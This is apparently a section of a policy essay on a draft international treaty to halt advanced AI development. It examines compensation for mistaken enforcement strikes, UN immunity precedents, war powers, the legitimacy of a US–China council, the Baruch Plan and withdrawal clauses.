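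Governments sometimes pay voluntarily for harm they cause. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said the CIA had been trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and got the location wrong. The United States paid $4.5 million to the families and the injured, and $28 million for damage to the embassy. The victims had a powerful government to negotiate for them, whereas a small country outside an AI agreement would have much less to bargain with.

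### Immunity and the cholera epidemic in Haiti

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so that one member's judges cannot control an organisation that belongs to many. In a 1999 opinion, the International Court of Justice treated this immunity as separate from responsibility for harm, and said that the UN might have to pay for damage its agents caused. But without a procedure outside the national courts, victims may have no way to obtain payment.

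The cholera epidemic in Haiti shows how people harmed by an international force can be left without a way to settle their claims. In October 2010 sewage from a base of Nepalese peacekeepers contaminated a river and started an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill. Under a 1946 convention, the UN has immunity but must provide a way to settle private claims. About 5,000 victims applied for compensation in 2011, but the UN refused to consider their claims, saying this would require a review of political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York, where an appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. That December the Secretary-General apologised for the UN's role and announced a $400 million plan for Haiti, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

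The relatives of those killed at Srebrenica could not sue the UN either. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the UN's immunity in 2013, although the relatives had no other way to bring a claim against it.

Any immunity for the MIRI coalition would have to come from the agreement, a separate treaty or national law. An immunity clause would not bind a state that never accepted it, so that state's courts might hear the claim. The families would still have to find coalition property they could seize.

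### Review for people under sanctions

Sanctions can also target the wrong person. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets. He did not learn the evidence against him and had no court in which to challenge it. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. It held that an EU law carrying out a Security Council decision must respect fundamental rights, including the right to know and answer the case against oneself, but it did not review the Council's decision itself. In a second judgment in 2013, it required EU authorities to show that at least one of their reasons for a freeze had a solid factual basis.

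After *Kadi*, European governments risked defeat in court if they froze people's assets solely because the Security Council had listed them. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove somebody takes effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the committee agree to keep the name, or one of them refers the case to the Council. The Council removed Kadi from the list in October 2012, after such a review.

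The office covers only the list for al-Qaida and the Islamic State group, and governments need not show it their secret evidence. But its creation shows that states can accept independent review of a security measure, and that a court can push them towards it. If an AI agreement froze the assets of engineers or chip dealers, it would need something similar from the start, or European courts might annul the freezes one by one.

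### What the MIRI draft's own review leaves out

The Executive Council's later review of a Protective Action has other gaps besides the American and Chinese vetoes. The review has no deadline, the Council need not publish the result, and victims have no right to take part.

Paragraph 4 requires enforcers to minimise civilian harm, and the Council is supposed to review compliance with the whole article, but failure to minimise that harm is not among the listed grounds for acting against an enforcer. If the Council finds fault, it can use only the Article XI measures, which Scher and colleagues designed for states that break the AI rules. More monitoring of the attacker's chips, for example, would not help civilians injured in an attack, and neither Article XI nor Article XII provides for compensation.

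The general duty to make reparation still applies because the draft does not exclude it. But Article XI leaves out the Chemical Weapons Convention's language encouraging states to refer disputes to the International Court of Justice. An injured government would have to rely on whatever jurisdiction the attacker had accepted elsewhere.

### Permission at home

A government that has international permission to attack also needs authority under its own constitution. In the United States, only Congress can declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without its approval, including the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

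A decision by a treaty body would add little to a president's legal authority. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, authority to go to war may not be inferred from a treaty unless Congress has passed a law that implements the treaty and specifically authorises the use of force. Courts have also been reluctant to treat such decisions as American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had taken after the Senate approved it, seeing a constitutional problem in letting an international body make domestic law. Under the MIRI draft, the Council needs American consent, so a president could instruct the American member to vote for an attack and then cite the vote as a reason to attack.

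In practice, the president would probably rely on his own constitutional powers and cite the Council's decision in support. President Truman cited Security Council resolutions when he sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a vote in Congress. In 2011 the Justice Department argued that President Obama could bomb Libya without congressional approval because the operation served important national interests, including the credibility of the Security Council, and was too limited to count as a war. The same argument would fit a single strike on a poorly defended data centre, but it would fit an attack on China very poorly.

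Congress could authorise force in advance when it approved the agreement. But presidents of both parties used the 2001 authorisation against those responsible for the September 11 attacks for more than twenty years, in many countries and against groups that did not exist in 2001. To guard against this, a law for AI enforcement could expire after a few years and require a separate vote before any attack on a nuclear power.

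Other governments have different constraints. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad, though the government can act first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards. British governments can order an attack without a vote, but in 2013 the House of Commons voted against strikes on Syria and the government gave up the plan. China's constitution gives decisions on war and peace to the National People's Congress, but the Communist Party leadership controls the armed forces in practice, so a vote in the Congress is not a real check on an enforcer.

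### Remedies that could work

The easiest remedy to set up would be a claims fund that pays victims without requiring proof that the attack was unlawful. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects works roughly this way. A state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

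Parties to an AI agreement could pay into the fund in proportion to their chips. An annual levy of $10 on each of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips would raise $200 million, many times what the United States paid for the embassy in Belgrade. That would not be enough to rebuild a large data centre, which can cost billions of dollars, so the attacker should pay for the rebuilding itself.

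A shared fund could make enforcers careless, because others would pay for most of their mistakes. An AI fund could follow the UN's model agreement with countries that supply peacekeepers, under which the UN pays the victims and can then recover the money from a country whose troops were grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Victims would not have to sue a foreign government, and a reckless enforcer would still bear the cost.

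Compensation could also strengthen deterrence. In the earlier example with five possible enforcers, the threat failed because cheating raised a government's expected loss from about 7 to about 16, an increase smaller than the gain of 10 from cheating. If a fund repaid half of what innocent governments lost, a government that obeyed the rules would expect to lose only about 3.5. Cheating would then add almost 13 to its expected loss, and the threat would deter again. The real effect would be smaller, because money cannot make up for deaths.

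The fund would need an independent panel to decide who was innocent. Non-parties and individuals should be able to apply to the panel, which should have perhaps 60 days to rule. Its findings could stand unless every member of the Executive Council voted to reject them. This would copy the Ombudsperson's procedure and reverse the Council's consensus rule, so an attacker on the Council could no longer block a finding alone. The United States and China could still reject a finding together.

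The panel would also need money to pay compensation. From 2007 a human rights panel in Kosovo heard complaints against the UN mission there and upheld many of them, but it could only make recommendations. In 2016 it found that the mission had violated the rights of Roma families it had housed in lead-contaminated camps, and recommended compensation. The UN expressed regret but, instead of paying compensation, set up a trust fund that relied on voluntary contributions.

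Both the panel and the fund would depend on evidence that the attacker holds. Article XII requires a public statement of an operation's purpose and target, but not of the grounds for suspicion. An agreement could require the attacker to give the panel its full file within a week and to publish a version without intelligence sources within a month. If the attacker refused, the panel could presume that the site was innocent and award compensation. Intelligence agencies would resist this, sometimes with good reason, since a published satellite image or intercepted message can show a rival what to hide. They could still keep the evidence secret, but their government would then have to pay for the damage.

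## Who would hold the power, and over whom

The victims of a mistaken attack may receive compensation and still ask what gave the attacker the right to decide. Philosophers treat that right as part of legitimacy. Social scientists also use the word for the belief that an institution has a right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, Max Weber thought this belief made a social order more stable than self-interest or habit could. But the belief can be wrong, since a council that hid its errors might be widely trusted without deserving it.

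### The right to rule

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. Under this standard, a legitimate institution is morally justified in making rules and attaching costs to breaking them, and those subject to the rules have a reason to comply whether or not they like a particular rule. An institution can be legitimate without being fully just. Governments disagree about what is just, and if each supported only institutions it considered fully just, they would have hardly any in common.

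Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of states cannot be enough, because many governments abuse the people on whose behalf they consent. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy may have no practical choice but to join, and its voters cannot consent for foreigners. A worldwide democracy is not feasible for now. The table applies each part of their own standard to the MIRI draft.

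| Requirement | Question | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Do democracies that respect rights continue to agree? | Those that join agree at first, but leaving is very costly |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Does the institution avoid persistent violations of basic human rights? | Depends on how enforcers treat civilians |
| Comparative benefit | Does it provide something that no feasible alternative would provide much better? | Yes, if ASI is as dangerous as the drafters think and no better design is feasible |
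| Integrity | Does it follow its own rules and pursue its stated goals? | Doubtful, since its two leading members can veto findings against themselves |
| Transparency | Can outsiders get the information they need to judge it? | Attackers publish a statement, but the Council need not publish its review |
| Openness to revision | Can outsiders challenge its goals and the people it answers to? | Parties meet every three years and may suggest amendments, which the Council may ignore |

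Buchanan and Keohane think an institution could fail one or two of the middle three tests and still be legitimate, if the alternative is bad enough and the institution is willing to correct the fault. MIRI's supporters could use this argument, since the alternative they fear is human extinction. But the draft's faults mostly benefit the two governments that would have to correct them. Buchanan and Keohane also use a weaker standard of legitimacy than philosophers usually apply to states, partly because most global institutions do not have coercive power. A body that can recommend air strikes should arguably have to meet a stricter standard.

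Accountability does not help if an institution answers to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane cite the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. Under the MIRI draft, only Council members would fund the coalition's regular budget. The United States and China would also appoint the head of the technical body, so its staff would have little reason to listen to anyone else.

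### Justifying an attack before and after

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), an earlier paper by the same two authors, was published the year after the invasion of Iraq. It argued that preventive force, which is used against threats that are not yet imminent, could be justified only under a system of rules that held governments accountable.

A government that wanted to attack would have to make a contract with a diverse group of states, present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. The attacker would face sanctions if the reviewers found against it, and the states that had opposed the attack would face sanctions if the reviewers found it justified. A government that could not get the Council's approval could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

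The penalties would in effect set a standard of proof. Suppose a government faces a penalty of *F* for supporting an unjustified attack and *D* for opposing a justified one, and it thinks the suspicion is true with probability *p*. If it cares only about the penalties, it should support the attack when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *D*). If *F* is four times *D*, the government has to be more than 80% sure that the suspicion is true.

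Article XII of the MIRI draft falls well short of this proposal. An attacker would not have to show anyone its evidence beforehand, and the Executive Council's later review could hardly be impartial if the United States or China had a stake in the result. Nobody would face a penalty for wrongly opposing an attack.

The 2004 proposal would be hard to apply to AI. Search teams could establish that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, but after a strike on a data centre, reviewers could not establish whether the project would have produced ASI. They could only count the chips and perhaps recover training records. If the opponents of an attack were wrong about ASI, everyone who could penalise them might be dead.

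The philosopher Steven Lee challenged the moral case for the proposal in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005). He objected that even under a fair procedure, a preventive attack may kill people who have harmed nobody.

Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of the coalition of democracies. They were more sympathetic to arrangements in which a state chooses in advance which other states may intervene on its territory, and in what circumstances. Under such an AI agreement, Poland could allow Germany, but not Russia, to destroy a hidden cluster in Poland. Article XII instead gives this permission to every party.

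*Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, by Buchanan and Keohane, outlines an informal system for holding states accountable for individual drone strikes. States would specify their decision-making procedures in advance and publicly justify particular strikes afterwards, and an ombudsperson would investigate possible abuses. Governments could adopt something similar for attacks on AI projects without waiting for a treaty.

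### The Baruch Plan

Governments have debated before whether to punish great powers for building a forbidden technology. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and do all dangerous nuclear work itself. The plan relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if a government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have warning.

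President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had added swift punishment for violators to the plan and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Acheson thought this added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule.

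Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes the American side of the bargain as a "pinky promise". The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto, because the United States could count on a majority in the UN.

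In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

Different wording might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin already had a bomb project, and the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study that attributes the Soviet rejection to fears that the plan would cement American dominance. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. That lesson assumes the American terms were best for humanity, which Moscow disputed.

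Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied these years for lessons about later technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government might back a plan because it expects its rival to reject it.

Extracts in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* list two conditions that help such schemes: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. By 1946 people had also seen what atomic bombs did to cities, but a future technology may do no visible harm before governments have to act. The AI incidents of 2026 were far less destructive than the bombing of Hiroshima, so an AI agreement backed by force might start with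 less public support than the Baruch Plan had.

The comparison with nuclear energy has limits. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear energy depends on well-defined techniques and specific, unevenly distributed materials, and that international organisations are often poorly suited to including private companies. Governments controlled nuclear technology in 1946, whereas companies build most of the leading AI models.

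The MIRI draft avoids the dispute over the veto by giving one each to the United States and China, and its limits would bind both countries from the start. States outside the Council could still make the rest of Gromyko's complaint, because the two countries could keep running models trained before the halt, including some far above the limit, while nobody else could train an equivalent.

### A council of two

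Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a halt needs both countries. They expect the Council to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, and they leave its membership to negotiators. But under their text, existing members would decide on any expansion by consensus and would not be required to admit anyone.

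The two governments would also have power over ordinary research. Unless the technical body had made an exception, any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country could refuse. A Brazilian university could therefore need permission from both the United States and China for a run of this size.

Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would probably keep it from joining an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound anyway, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then have to follow rules that China could help change, but would have no vote on them itself.

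The argument that a halt needs both powers justifies giving each a veto over the rules, but not letting the two decide alone on using force against third countries. An agreement could require the consent of both powers and a majority of the other parties before anyone attacked a non-party. Each power would keep its veto, but the two could no longer attack without the support of most other parties. This would require removing Article XII's permission for any single party to attack.

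Powerful states would in practice be largely exempt from enforcement because of their vetoes and nuclear weapons, and their allies might be too. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund was more lenient in the 1990s towards countries with rich and powerful patrons. Uneven enforcement does not make every act of enforcement wrong, just as a thief is not excused because other thieves escaped. But the objection to it is stronger when the states that escape also wrote the rules, and when their violations would be the most dangerous.

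The MIRI draft would limit the United States and China too. It would ban large training runs for everyone and put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons.

### Pretexts and permanent emergencies

Article XII's ban on using enforcement as a pretext for conquest or regime change would bind the United States and China only weakly, since each could veto a finding against itself. Even an impartial panel would struggle to judge motives, because governments usually have several. The panel would do better to ask whether the attacker hit targets unrelated to AI, or stayed in the country after the chips were gone.

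The halt could outlast the danger. The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect it might have to last for decades. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse. They add that leaders may want to solve problems such as unemployment first. Most of these conditions are hard to measure, and either Council member could block an end to the halt by asking for more progress.

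Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers and data centres, but argue that the present course is worse because whoever controlled an aligned ASI, possibly between one and ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This is a serious argument for some kind of halt but a weaker defence of this draft, because the test of comparative benefit also requires considering whether another agreement could prevent the same danger with better safeguards.

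As one remedy, Finke proposes that the limits last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If governments could not agree on the conditions within that time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke rates a fixed term highly for ease of verification and precedent, but low for accuracy, since the date would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Companies could also spend the last year preparing to race.

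Negotiators could let the training limits continue but have the permission to use force expire unless the parties renewed it. A deadlock would then end the riskier power, the use of force, while leaving the training limits in place.

### States that never agreed

The moral case for acting against non-parties is simpler than the legal one. People don't need a neighbour's consent to stop him from storing explosives next to their house. Similarly, if a project anywhere could kill everyone, its government has no right to impose that risk on people who never accepted it. Buchanan and Keohane's theory gives this some support, since they argue that a people's right to govern itself is not absolute, and that an institution would not become illegitimate just because a democracy waging an unjust war objected to it.

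This argument applies to the leading powers too. If it is sound, Kenya and Uruguay already have a claim against the American and Chinese companies whose models are closest to ASI. A coalition led by the United States and China could make the argument honestly only after stopping its own projects.

The argument supports stopping a project that really is dangerous, but not every rule meant to keep states far from danger. A training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP might produce only a better translation program. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a reasonable ground for asking states to join an agreement, but a much weaker one for bombing a state that has refused.

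Enforcement also puts outsiders at risk. An attack on a nuclear power could start a war that kills people in countries that never joined the agreement and were never consulted. Anyone who objects to imposing catastrophic risks on people without their consent has to count this risk too.

Non-parties would also lose benefits. A poor country that stays within the limits gives up possible gains in medicine or farming, partly for the safety of richer countries that already have better models. Guaranteed access to existing models would be a fair return and would give reluctant governments a reason to join other than threats.

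### Leaving as a test of consent

Buchanan and Keohane hold that consent must be substantially voluntary to make an institution legitimate. If a small country stayed out of the MIRI agreement, it would lose access to AI chips and might face attack, so its signature would be weak evidence of free consent. Consent also means more if a state can withdraw it, but the country would lose its AI hardware if it left later.

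But an arms control agreement would protect nobody if states could leave it easily. On the assumptions used earlier, a state that left with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 29 days.

| Agreement | Notice | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, leaving in 2002 |
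| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Nobody, according to Finke |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan, giving notice in 1934 |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | |
| MIRI draft | 12 months, with removal or disabling of hardware | |

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because he worries mainly about a state outside the agreement buying enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up. Even then, a state might try to leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal in some cases after a fundamental change of circumstances.

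The MIRI draft uses the notice period to make the departing state harmless. Finke's four-month notice period would preserve more sovereignty, but it would give the other members little time to respond if members were racing each other.

North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a government can exploit a notice period. Article X of the treaty requires three months' notice (not six, as Finke states). North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after inspectors had asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, and suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, it revived the old notice and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many governments still do not accept that it left.

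The MIRI draft does not address this trick. A sentence providing that a suspended notice starts again from the beginning would prevent it.

Handing over hardware has a partial precedent in Resolution 1887 of 2009, in which the Security Council encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve a right to take it back if the buyer left its inspection agreement. That right covers only equipment the state bought on those terms. Under the MIRI draft, countries would also have to hand over chips they had made themselves, which is harder to defend as taking back something the country got from others.

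### What other governments want

In July 2025 China called for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but did not propose giving it the power to use force. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) describes China as the first major power to formally propose a body of this kind. The post adds its own suggestions, which China has not necessarily accepted. It recommends a treaty-based organisation for civil AI that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share technology and computing power. All states would have equal status in its main assembly, which would give poorer countries some leverage. Military AI would need separate treaties.

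The 20 countries whose leaders first backed the September 2026 Call also asked for standards and verification. Many middle powers have few means of enforcing AI rules even at home. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI in places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI models had power to act on the results. Schwab and colleagues think such states cannot individually write binding treaties that constrain frontier companies, but could build the machinery that makes treaties work. Testing laboratories and inspection teams in several countries would also reduce reliance on American and Chinese intelligence to establish the facts.

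Some regions have had little say even in the milder agreements. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention. Five were Latin American, but none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers only in 2025, after it had finished the text.

Public opinion is also uncertain. Finke cites surveys suggesting that people in the United States and Britain would support limits on AI development, but notes that there is little data from most countries. Someone who favours a limit may still oppose bombing a foreign data centre to enforce it. A useful survey would describe the likely deaths and the risk of retaliation, and include people in the countries most likely to be attacked.
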